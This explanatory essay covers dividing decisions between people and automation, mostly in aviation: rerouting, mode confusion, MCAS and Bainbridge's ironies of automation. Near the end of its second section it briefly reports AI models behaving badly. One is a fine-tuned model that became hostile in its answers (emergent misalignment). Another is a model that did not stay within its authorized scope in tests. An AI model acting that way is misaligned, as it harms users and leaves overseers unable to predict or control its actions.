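# Automation, unpredictability and the division of decisions between people and computers

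## What it means to divide decisions between people and computers

People and computers jointly control airliners, power stations and air traffic control centres. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height while the crew plans the descent. Software regulates a chemical plant minute by minute while a few people watch from a control room. For each system, somebody had to choose which functions to give to people, which to give to machines, and which the two would share. Engineers and psychologists call that choice *function allocation*. It is hardest when the function is a decision, because handing a decision to a computer also changes what the people around it know and what they can still do.

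Automation has several definitions. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines it as a device or system that partly or fully does something a human operator used to do. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) quotes a wider definition from an encyclopaedia, which also includes work that would be impossible without machines. For dividing decisions, the useful definition is a machine carrying out, wholly or partly, a function that a person did or could do, because there is nothing to divide if no person could do the job. By this definition, an autopilot is automation, and so is a program that only ranks three routes and leaves a person to pick one.

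The *operator* is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works. Aviation documents often use the word to mean the airline or company that flies the aircraft.

### A storm across the route

Suppose an airliner is cruising across the United States and a line of thunderstorms builds across its planned route. A person or a computer has to choose a new route.

Several people could choose a flight's route around a storm, and so could a computer. The pilots have weather radar and can see the nearest storm cells. A controller on the ground can see the other aircraft in one block of airspace (a *sector*) and must keep them safely apart. In the same control centre, a traffic manager handles whole streams of flights. At the airline, a dispatcher planned the flight and follows its progress. A computer can test far more routes against the forecast than any of these people has time for.

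*A Concept for Tactical Reroute Generation, Evaluation and Coordination* (Stewart, Askey and Hokit, 2012) describes how flights ordinarily get around a storm. Each crew asks the controller for clearance, which is permission to fly a given path. The controller negotiates the limits of the deviation by radio with one crew at a time, and the flights end up scattered across the sector on paths that nobody planned. As an alternative, the paper proposes software for the traffic manager. The software identifies flights likely to meet the storm in the next 15 to 90 minutes, suggests routes around it, and scores each route on eleven measures, such as weather avoidance and crowding. The traffic manager chooses which problems to act on, and can accept a suggestion, change it or draw a route by hand.

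*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes a related tool that NASA and American Airlines tried out in Texas in 2012. The computer scanned flights already in the air and listed a flight whenever it found a route that would save five minutes or more. An airline coordinator reviewed the route, could change it, and took a printed picture of it to the dispatcher. If the dispatcher agreed, he or she could send the route to the crew, who could then ask the controller for it. The coordinator, dispatcher, crew and controller could each stop a route the computer had proposed.

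*Decision authority* is the right to make a choice take effect, with or without someone else's approval. The computer in Texas had none, while each of the people had some. In aviation, how much each person has depends on the circumstances. The company operating a flight may refuse a reroute and choose instead to wait on the ground, divert to another airport or ask to keep the original route, according to guidance from NBAA, the American business aviation association. In a weather emergency, the pilot may deviate from a clearance but should tell the controller when possible, according to AVweb's *Navigating the Nasties*.

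Controllers also turn down pilots' requests to deviate around weather. Flying's *Unveiling the Hidden Dynamics* gives two usual reasons: the deviation would bring the aircraft too close to others, or the controller's radar shows no weather there, so the request makes no sense to the controller. The second is a failure of *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Neither person has full situation awareness, because the pilot is aware of the storm and the controller of the traffic. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes the same gap between controllers and airlines, who negotiate reroutes by voice, one flight at a time, with no shared view of the available routes.

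*Workload* is the demand that a task places on the operator's limited attention and time. Guiding a string of crews around a storm gives a controller a heavy workload, and a computer that finds routes could relieve some of it. But the computer can also create work. During three months of the Texas trial, the program proposed reroutes for 637 flights, and the airline's staff had time to evaluate 156 of them.

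*Supervisory control* describes a person's role when the machine does more of the job. The person sets goals for the automation, watches it and intervenes, without controlling each action directly. The traffic manager in the scheme of Stewart and colleagues has part of this role, because the manager can set how wide a band of clear air a route must have, and the software searches within that limit. The role would clearly be supervisory control if the software also sent its routes straight to the aircraft unless the manager intervened.

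Authority can also move from one person to another without a computer being involved. In the 1990s, American planners discussed "free flight", a scheme that would give pilots more choice of path and more responsibility for staying clear of one another. The National Research Council's panel pointed out that a controller who loses authority to pilots may need much the same changes in workstation design as one who loses it to automation. In both cases, the controller has to find out where the aircraft are going because the decision is made elsewhere.

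The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, now plans routes with a national computer system called SMART. According to the FAA's undated fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system uses AI to predict traffic from schedules, weather and airport capacity, and recommends routes and departure times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA switched it on around Washington in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by 12 November it covered all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft in cruise, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

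At the launch, the US transportation secretary said that it is "always going to be a human that manages the airspace". FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (2026) adds that FAA staff and the leadership of local facilities are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. Both statements make clear who has the authority to decide, but not how much is left for a person to decide once software has processed some 200 streams of data and proposed an answer. The same question applies to the route software that Alaska Airlines bought from SMART's maker. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) says that the software "doesn't decide" the route; the dispatcher does, but only by choosing among options the software found.

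### Four kinds of unpredictability

People use the word "unpredictable" of at least four different things, and arguments about automation go wrong when they slide from one to another.

*Environmental uncertainty* is uncertainty about events outside the human-machine system, such as the storm. Stewart and colleagues note that forecasts of thunderstorms and traffic two to six hours ahead are unreliable enough to make traffic managers overcautious, and that forecasts for the next 15 to 90 minutes are better. The way decisions are divided can change how early someone has to act on a forecast, though it can't make the weather more regular.

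People vary as well. Two crews facing the same storm cell may fly around opposite sides of it, and the controller cannot be sure which side each will choose without asking. Stewart and colleagues attribute much of the complexity controllers face in bad weather to "the unpredictability of pilot deviations". Instructions don't remove this unpredictability entirely. The National Research Council's panel observed that a pilot may be unable to comply with an instruction or may follow it incorrectly.

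Automation can also be unpredictable to its operator, to the degree that the operator, given what they know, is uncertain about what it will do next. Even a deterministic program can surprise its operator. A traffic manager who doesn't know how the software weighs its eleven measures can't predict which route it will rank first, although the arithmetic is fixed. *Modes* are a common source of this uncertainty. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. Janssen and colleagues give the example of a car with two kinds of cruise control, an ordinary one that holds the set speed and an adaptive one that will also slow the car down. A driver who is mistaken about which one is on will mispredict what the car will do.

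In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and that people may not understand how a machine did its task until long after it has finished. Human criticism would then come too late to be useful.

Finally, a whole system can be unpredictable when many parts interact, even if each part is well understood. The FAA had an example on the very day it launched SMART. As Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) tells it, a circuit blew at an air traffic facility in Philadelphia. Officials tried to switch to the backup line and found that a railway construction crew in New Jersey had accidentally cut it. The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast, including those at two of New York's airports. Blown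 circuits and severed cables are ordinary events, and the trouble lay in the combination. (The National Research Council's panel had used a very similar case in 1998, in which a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to New York's approach control. The panel doubted that any reliability analyst would have projected it.)

A design can reduce one of these and increase another. In the storm example, if traffic managers move all the flights onto one planned route well ahead of time, the controller no longer has to guess which way each crew will turn. But the managers then have to rely on an earlier, less certain forecast, so the plan is more exposed to the weather. If they instead wait for a better forecast and let software choose the routes at the last moment, the weather is less of a problem, but the controller has to guess what the software will recommend next. In the Texas trial,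 the list refreshed every 12 seconds.

Rerouting may also crowd other sectors, because the best route for each flight individually may send them all through the same gap in the storm and into a neighbouring controller's airspace. To prevent this, the Texas trial barred reroutes through any sector that was over capacity or that the software predicted would exceed capacity within 30 minutes. None of this proves that automation makes matters worse on balance, but a claim that it makes things "more predictable" is incomplete unless it is clear what has become more predictable, and to whom.

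### Two starting points for design

Much automation exists because people are unpredictable in the second sense. They tire, they differ from each other, and they do the same job differently on different days. *Human factors in control* (Hollnagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by a veteran safety researcher, summarizes the conventional engineering view that humans are "too imprecise, variable, and slow" and that automation can make up for it. This view is partly right. The National Research Council's panel listed the things that skilled controllers do badly, including three that a storm requires at once: noticing rare and unexpected events, working out where several aircraft will be a few minutes ahead, and holding a complicated problem in memory while solving it.

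Wiener thought the wish to be rid of human variability also had a less respectable side. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he used the term "gadget worshiper" for a type of engineer whose reasons for automating go beyond legitimate curiosity. He wrote that many of the "devoted priests of power" are impatient with "man's undependability and unpredictability". Such a person picks meek subordinates and is delighted to discover that a machine is meeker. Wiener also suspected a desire to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on a device that nobody fully understands and that seems objective, though he admitted that this motive was harder to establish in any concrete case.

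This is polemic, and Wiener offered no evidence about how many engineers fit the portrait. He wanted people and computers each to do what suits them, and called for a study of mixed systems without prejudice for or against machines. His lasting argument was practical. When people pursue a goal themselves, they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and can turn back in time. If designers build this whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose that chance. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree coming.

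Human-centred design starts from the concern that people should keep the authority, information, time and skill to direct the system and override it. In the National Research Council panel's version, designers should choose what to automate so as to compensate for human weaknesses and exploit human strengths, involve users in developing the tools, test the tools with people in the loop and introduce them gradually. The panel flatly rejected automating a function just because the technology exists.

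The two approaches overlap a good deal in practice, since a technology-centred engineer may fit an override and a human-centred one may automate heavily. They disagree mainly about human variability. On the technology-centred view, it is a source of failure that good engineering removes. Hollnagel argues in his slides that it is also the source of most success. The conditions of work are never fully specified in advance, so people adjust what they do, and because their adjustments are approximate, they sometimes go wrong. If he is right, an engineer who removes the variability removes some of the recoveries along with the errors. For example, a crew that turns left to avoid a storm cell missing from the forecast is unpredictable to the controller, but it also keeps its passengers out of the storm. In the slides, Hollnagel asserts the value of variability more than he demonstrates it. Still,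 his argument makes the override look less simple than Wiener's handle because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation", the operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

Dividing decisions between people and computers raises the factual question of whether giving more decisions to a computer reduces predictability and, if so, which of the four kinds and for whom. It also raises the design question of who should decide what. Paul Fitts's 1951 list based the answer on what people and machines each do better. A later ten-level scale, running from no computer assistance to a computer that ignores the human, made the division a matter of degree.

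## Why more automation can make a system harder to predict

Automation can make a system more regular but leave its operator less sure what it will do next. For example, flights may run closer to schedule while the people monitoring them are less sure why one has just turned left. How much harder it becomes to predict the system depends on how decisions were transferred from the operator to the computer and how much of the decision-making the operator can still see.

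### How the operator loses sight of the decision

A person who picks a route knows which one it is, but if software picks it, the person has to predict the choice, ask for it, or wait and see. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, compares automation to an assistant who books travel. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" chooses the booking site, the flight and the hotel, whereas a longer order settles most of these in advance. In Miller's terms, the first assistant has more autonomy because he or she makes decisions that the supervisor would otherwise have to make. Miller was defining levels of automation here, but it also follows that the traveller who gives the short order doesn't know which flight to expect.

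Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. An operator could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, and the planning software filled in the rest. Shared knowledge can make such delegated choices fairly predictable. Miller points out that a trained team told only that the day's task was to shut down an enemy airfield would already have a good general picture of the mission, because everyone knows that it involves flying in, attacking and flying out. The machine's choices are harder to predict when they depend on things the operator doesn't know.

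Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, observes that automation carries out a procedure more consistently than any person, but that it must first select the right procedure, and the selection depends on data from its sensors. If a sensor ices up, the software applies the correct rule to a false reading, so even an operator who knows the rules by heart may mispredict what it will do.

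An automated system's modes can also be hidden from its operator. *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) describes such systems mathematically, giving each mode its own objectives, data and algorithms, along with a way of judging when another mode would do better. The system may switch modes when some number crosses a threshold. To predict what it will do, the operator needs to know which mode is active and how close the system is to switching. Beggs and Tucker propose showing this as a point moving in a geometric figure whose corners are the basic modes, so that a person could see a change of mode approaching.

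Automation also becomes harder to predict when its parts interact. Beggs and Tucker count a combination of active modes as a mode in its own right. If *n* basic modes can be active together in any combination, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 modes, so three basic modes give up to seven and ten give up to 1,023. Many of these combinations will be impossible or harmless in a real system, but an operator who has learned the ten basic modes one at a time has not learned how they behave in combination. Systems that belong to different people can also interact. If two airlines' rerouting programs send too many flights through the same gap in a storm, neither dispatcher could have foreseen it by studying only their own program.

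Finally, designers cannot foresee every case. Cummings calls optimization algorithms "notoriously brittle" because they can account only for the measurable variables that somebody judged important during design. When weather or an enemy's movements affect the outcome, nobody can list every relevant variable beforehand. The software will usually produce an answer anyway, and in a case it wasn't designed for, the answer may surprise the designer as much as the operator. Beggs and Tucker go further and say absolute predictability is impossible, because equipment, software and people all fail and attackers try to make them fail. They are surely right, but a system without computers can't be perfectly predictable either, so this isn't a reason to prefer people.

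Better displays and training can help a good deal with hidden modes and data, but much less with a case that nobody imagined, because nobody knows what to put on the display. Even the problems they could reduce often go unaddressed. In *How to make automation a good solution to the current problems*, a position paper for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Drogoul and Palanque (2019) ask how users can foresee the future states of automation, which they consider one of the critical questions about it. They partly blame the division of knowledge between professions. Psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction know about the problem, but their subjects aren't core to the training of the engineers who build the systems.

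### Competence, workload and unpredictability

People accept being less able to predict a system mostly because automation saves them work. Harry Funk and Christopher Miller came to see this as a three-way trade-off after working on "associate" systems for American military pilots. These programs inferred what the crew was trying to do and rearranged the displays and automation to suit. The usual argument for them was that a system fits its circumstances better if someone keeps adjusting it, and that software could take over that work.

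Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* added unpredictability to the account, defining it as a system's tendency to do things in ways "other than expected/desired by the human user", whether or not those ways were technically right. A system can reach a given degree of adaptiveness if the human manages more, which raises workload, if the automation manages more, which raises unpredictability, or through a mixture of the two. They concluded that it is "probably impossible" to both reduce workload and have perfect predictability in any system that must adapt to complex circumstances.

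For example, a driver tells a passenger that they need milk, and soon afterwards the navigation aid says to turn right. The driver can't tell whether the aid has adjusted to the change of plan or is still directing them home. The instruction may be correct, but without some sign of which destination the aid is using, the driver has no good reason to trust it.

Miller and Raja Parasuraman gave the idea its better-known form in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They replaced adaptiveness with competence, meaning how well the people and machines perform together in the conditions they meet, and drew the relation between competence, workload and unpredictability as a triangle that a designer can adjust. If competence stays fixed, a supervisor who hands functions to subordinates has less work but is less certain how those functions will turn out. Taking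 the functions back has the opposite effect. The same trade-off applies when a manager delegates to a new colleague, so it isn't specific to computers.

Miller and Parasuraman also allowed that better design can sometimes reduce workload and unpredictability together. This is sensible, but it makes the trade-off hard to refute, because a defender can credit any arrangement with less work and fewer surprises to better design. The triangle also has no units, so it is best taken as a warning to look for a hidden drawback when someone offers an improvement. It can't tell a designer how large that drawback will be. Funk and Miller's definition also confuses what the user expects with what the user wants, since a pilot may fully expect automation to do something irritating.

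Funk and Miller's experience with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopters, suggests that the tradeoff can still be worthwhile. In realistic simulated missions, crews using it had a significantly lower workload than crews without it, even though the software tracked their intentions imperfectly and pilots reported having to correct or override it "Now and Then". One display showed the two crew members the software's estimate of the mission's state and each person's main tasks, and gave them some control over both. Pilots rated its usefulness 4.25 out of 5. Funk and Miller think the display may have contributed to the good results. The rating doesn't support a stronger claim, because pilots can like a display without predicting the automation any better.

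When the same software compared possible arrangements of the cockpit displays, it also penalized those that put information where the pilot wouldn't expect it. It could still choose such an arrangement if the gain was large enough. The designers thus included the pilot's expectations in the optimization, whereas many designers would have left them to training.

### Putting a number on surprise

The mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, makes the trade-off more exact. If an operator gives the possible actions of a machine the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

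H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In a hypothetical case, software can send a flight around a storm by any of eight routes, and the traffic manager thinks them equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so the manager would need three yes-or-no questions to find out the route. If the manager forbids the software to use a neighbouring sector and only two routes remain, the entropy falls to 1 bit. If the software instead announces its route before the aircraft turns, the entropy falls to 0 bits, but the manager has to read the announcement.

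For example, suppose 30 flights an hour need rerouting, working out a route by hand takes two minutes, and reading an announced route takes 20 seconds.

| Arrangement | Uncertainty about each route | Manager's time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Manager works out every route | 0 bits | 60 minutes |
| Software chooses among eight routes without announcing | 3 bits | None |
| Manager sets a limit once; software chooses between two routes | 1 bit | A minute or two |
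| Software announces every route first | 0 bits | 10 minutes |
| Every flight takes the same fixed detour | 0 bits | None |

The account has to include competence because the fixed detour requires no work from the manager and is predictable, but works poorly when a storm is moving. Limiting the software causes a milder form of the same problem, because the best route may be one of the six that the manager ruled out.

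The table makes announcing every route look better than it is. It shows 50 of the 60 minutes saved and no uncertainty left, but it allows only 20 seconds per route, which is enough time to read a route but not to judge it. A manager who also wants to know why the software chose a route, and whether another would be better, will soon use up the time saved. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that in most circumstances people cannot be aware of everything that automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them any mental work. The airline staff in the Texas rerouting trial had this problem when the computer proposed more reroutes than they could evaluate.

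Experience can partly replace an announcement. Suppose the manager learns over several weeks that the software selects the northernmost route nine times in ten and the other seven equally often the rest of the time. The manager's uncertainty falls from 3 bits of entropy to 0.75, though the software hasn't changed. A newcomer still has 3 bits of uncertainty about it.

Entropy measures expected surprise, not the quality of a decision. Software that always steers into the storm leaves the manager with less uncertainty (0 bits) than software that tosses a coin between two excellent routes (1 bit). Entropy is also calculated from the operator's own probabilities, so a person who is confident and wrong will have very low entropy until the moment of surprise. The surprise at a single event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the person gave it beforehand, so an event put at one in a thousand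 brings about 10 bits. Many of the surprises that pilots report from automated cockpits seem to fit this pattern, with the pilots unaware of any uncertainty until the aircraft did something they didn't expect.

### Mode confusion

An invented, simplified autopilot with four modes shows how such confidence can go wrong. In Hold it keeps the aircraft at its present height. In Climb it climbs towards the height the pilot has set on a dial and will level off there. When the aircraft gets within 1,000 feet of that height, the autopilot switches itself to Capture and eases the aircraft into level flight. In Open Climb it simply keeps climbing.

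The pilot has a simpler picture with only two modes, Climb and Hold. The pilot thinks of Capture, if at all, as the last part of a climb.

| Autopilot's mode | What happens | Autopilot's next mode | Pilot's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Pilot sets a greater height | Climb | Climb |
| Climb | Aircraft nears the set height | Capture | Climb |
| Capture | Aircraft reaches the set height | Hold | Hold |
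| Capture | Pilot sets a greater height | Open Climb | Climb |

The simpler picture usually works. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet and the controller clears it to 12,000. If the pilot turns the dial at 8,500 feet, the aircraft levels off at 12,000. If the pilot turns it at 9,500 feet, the autopilot has already gone into Capture, so the same turn puts it into Open Climb and the aircraft climbs past 12,000 feet, perhaps towards another aircraft. The program is deterministic and does what its designers specified.

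Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), devised a test that finds this sort of fault before anyone flies. The analyst writes one model of the machine and another of what the operator believes about it, based on the display and the manual, then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events. The design fails if the models ever differ about the mode in a way that matters for the operator's task. It also fails if the machine can make a change that is missing from the operator's model, or if that model predicts a change that the machine won't make. In the example, the test would flag the fourth row of the table but not the second, because calling Capture "Climb" does no harm as long as the aircraft is going to level off where the pilot expects.

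The operator's model doesn't have to be complete to pass. It can merge any modes that behave alike for the purpose at hand, and a good one will merge many, because pilots have other things to remember. But the display must not merge modes that respond differently to the same action. If the invented autopilot shows the word "climb" in both Climb and Capture, a pilot who relies on that word alone can't predict which of two results the same input will produce. A designer could show Capture separately and teach pilots about it, or could change the autopilot so that a new height always replaces the old one. The second remedy seems better to me because it gives pilots nothing more to learn.

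The test is reliable only if its two models are accurate. The analyst takes the operator's beliefs from the manual and the display, but a tired pilot's beliefs may be less accurate. Degani and Heymann applied the method to the autopilot of a modern airliner, so it can be used on real systems, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly as a system gains functions.

For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated flight with events designed to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its planned path. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the events revealed gaps in their knowledge of how it worked and in their awareness of its current mode. Such gaps could matter in an unusual situation when pilots have little time.

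Sarter and Woods then asked whether a more advanced aircraft would solve the problem. In *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (1997), they gathered accounts of automation surprises from 167 pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority than that of earlier airliners. They followed this in 2000 with a study in which 18 A320 pilots flew a full simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed more likely to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts might be the reason.

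These studies are good evidence that trained pilots can misunderstand automation they use regularly. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the experimenters deliberately introduced the difficult events and the survey was designed to collect surprises. The studies also can't show how many errors of other kinds the automation prevented, because the same pilots didn't fly the same scenario with less automation.

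### Automation that pilots had not heard of

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about one of its automated functions because Boeing did not describe it in their manuals or training. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, when pilots have most reason to think that they alone are flying. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

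On 29 October 2018, false readings from a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crew countered it many times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted a stabilizer movement that was pushing the nose down, but it did not interrupt MCAS. A pilot who pulled back to stop the movement was therefore relying on how earlier 737s behaved. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor.

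The designers had also misjudged what the pilots would face. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real failure, the same false reading also set off several other warnings, which the crew had to interpret all at once.

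After the Lion Air crash, Boeing informed airlines about MCAS and directed pilots to an existing procedure for switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched it off on 10 March 2019, but could not move the stabilizer adequately by hand. The motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Knowing what the automation might do gave the crew a better chance of recognizing the failure, but not the time or the physical means to recover from it.

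### Trucks that were too predictable

Cummings describes a case that seems to contradict this argument, because replacing people with automation made behaviour too predictable. Mining companies use driverless trucks to shuttle between loading and unloading points, day and night and in all weathers. Unless engineers program in some variation, the trucks drive over exactly the same tracks each time and wear ruts in the road, which cause trouble for vehicles with human drivers.

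Several steps in the argument don't apply at the mine. The trucks have a simple job with few choices along the way, and they work in a far more orderly environment than a public road or a stormy sky. The programmed variation also reduces predictability less than it might seem to. If a truck picks at random among eight slightly different tracks along the same road, an observer has 3 bits of uncertainty about where its wheels will go and none about its destination. The other drivers need to know the destination, the road and roughly how much room to leave.

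And yet the ruts are themselves a small example of an unforeseen effect. Anyone could have predicted the path of a single truck. The damage came from many exact repetitions, and it fell on other vehicles. (Cummings mentions the trucks only briefly and gives no measurements, so they establish that automation can be extremely regular and not much about how mines perform.)

The trucks also show that the effect of automation on predictability depends on who is predicting. A person who hands over a choice used to know the answer, more or less, from having made it, so delegation tends to leave their uncertainty unchanged or increase it. Everyone else already had to predict a human being, and they gain if the machine is more regular. The driver of another truck at the mine gains in this way. An air traffic controller might too, if software that followed a known rule replaced a series of crews who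 each chose their own way around a storm. The crews, however, would now have to predict which way the software would send them.

Automation can also make a system more predictable for the person who delegates, if it does the job more steadily than they could. An autopilot holds a height better than a tired pilot, so the pilot who engages it knows more precisely where the aircraft will be in ten minutes. Cummings finds automation best suited to such work, where uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable, and notes that process plants, including nuclear reactors, are heavily automated because the rules for changing their state are well established. Drogoul and Palanque make a similar point about driverless trains, which move in one dimension through a fully controlled environment. Even there, people supervise the whole system, and if the supervision fails, as on the Orlyval line near Paris,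 the operator suspends the service.

Such predictability can take a long time to achieve. Drogoul and Palanque trace automatic landing from prototypes in the early 1940s to its first certification, on the Caravelle airliner, in December 1968. Engineers automated control of pitch, thrust and roll along the way, but the finished system still had limits, such as a ban on use in tailwinds above 10 knots. Within those limits, a pilot has good reason to know what the system will do, partly because they exclude conditions in which nobody has shown that it works.

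Automation tends to make a system easier to predict when it follows a stable rule that the operator understands, uses inputs that the operator can check, and runs in conditions that its designers have tested. It tends to make prediction harder when its response depends on a mode or reading that the operator cannot see, when it interacts with other automation in ways that nobody has analyzed, or when conditions fall outside those tested. The same autopilot may be easy to predict for nine hours of a flight, then hard to predict for two minutes after a sensor ices over.

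Systems that learn their behaviour from data make these conditions harder to meet, because nobody wrote the rule that the operator would need to understand. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. A model that oversteps its authority occasionally is harder to predict than one that always does, because the person delegating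 a task can't be sure what it will do on that run. Testing reduces this uncertainty slowly. If a model stays within its scope in all of 100 independent test runs, its failure rate could still be nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and even that figure assumes that later tasks resemble the test tasks.

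## What happens when people must take over from automation

Many automated systems run themselves in normal conditions and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. The person must then do the system's job at short notice, sometimes just after it has behaved unexpectedly. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic explanation of why people tend to do this badly, and much of the later research tests parts of it.

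### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Operators still do whatever the designer could not automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They also have to check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moving a plant from one setting to another makes few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. The operator may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when the plant is already behaving oddly, so they need more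 skill than average.

Taking over also requires general knowledge of how the plant behaves. Operators develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that they would understand or remember much of it from a classroom. They also need to know what the process is doing now and what it is likely to do next. She noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

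Bainbridge thought it was often impossible for people to monitor automation. They can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so the designer adds an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Operators may have to keep a log to make them pay attention, but they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

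Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which gave operators the practice they needed for the hard parts. Bainbridge thought it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

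In the paper, Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Her argument doesn't apply equally to every system. She sorted failures partly by how much time they allow. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically. If it can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If it will fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her argument is strongest for the cases in between, where the process can't simply stop and a person has perhaps a minute or two, as with an aircraft in flight.

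### Why people take over badly

Researchers call an operator *out of the loop* when he or she has lost the awareness or practice needed to take over. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The oldest finding is that people are poor at sustaining attention. Bainbridge claimed that nobody can keep watch effectively for more than half an hour, relying on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which their performance changed little. Bainbridge's claim is therefore too strong for signals that occur every few minutes, though a fault that occurs once in several years is much harder to detect. Giving the watcher something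 to do may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), Peter Hancock found that people responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

Over-reliance is a different problem, because the operator could notice the fault but is looking elsewhere. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. Automation handled one of the tasks, which was to detect engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch any that it missed. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of the missed faults; when it varied, they caught about four-fifths. People who had only the engine display to watch caught nearly all of them. So the volunteers were capable of monitoring the automation, but those with other work to do gave it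 less attention once it seemed consistent. (It was also far less reliable than a real autopilot, and a busy pilot has even better reasons to look elsewhere.)

An operator may also look at the right display and still not understand the situation. Choosing an action forces a person to work out what the readings mean, but someone who only approves the computer's choices can skip that work. Bainbridge pointed out that automation can also hide a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for the fault will hold the readings steady. The operator may then see nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. Operators can also misjudge which mode the automation is in, a problem known as mode confusion.

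Skill loss takes longer, and some skills last better than others. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even though many said they practised little. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. These results support Bainbridge's claim about skill loss for the thinking skills, but mostly not for the manual ones. They also suggest that occasional hand-flying won't be enough to maintain the thinking skills if the pilot leaves the navigation computer on.

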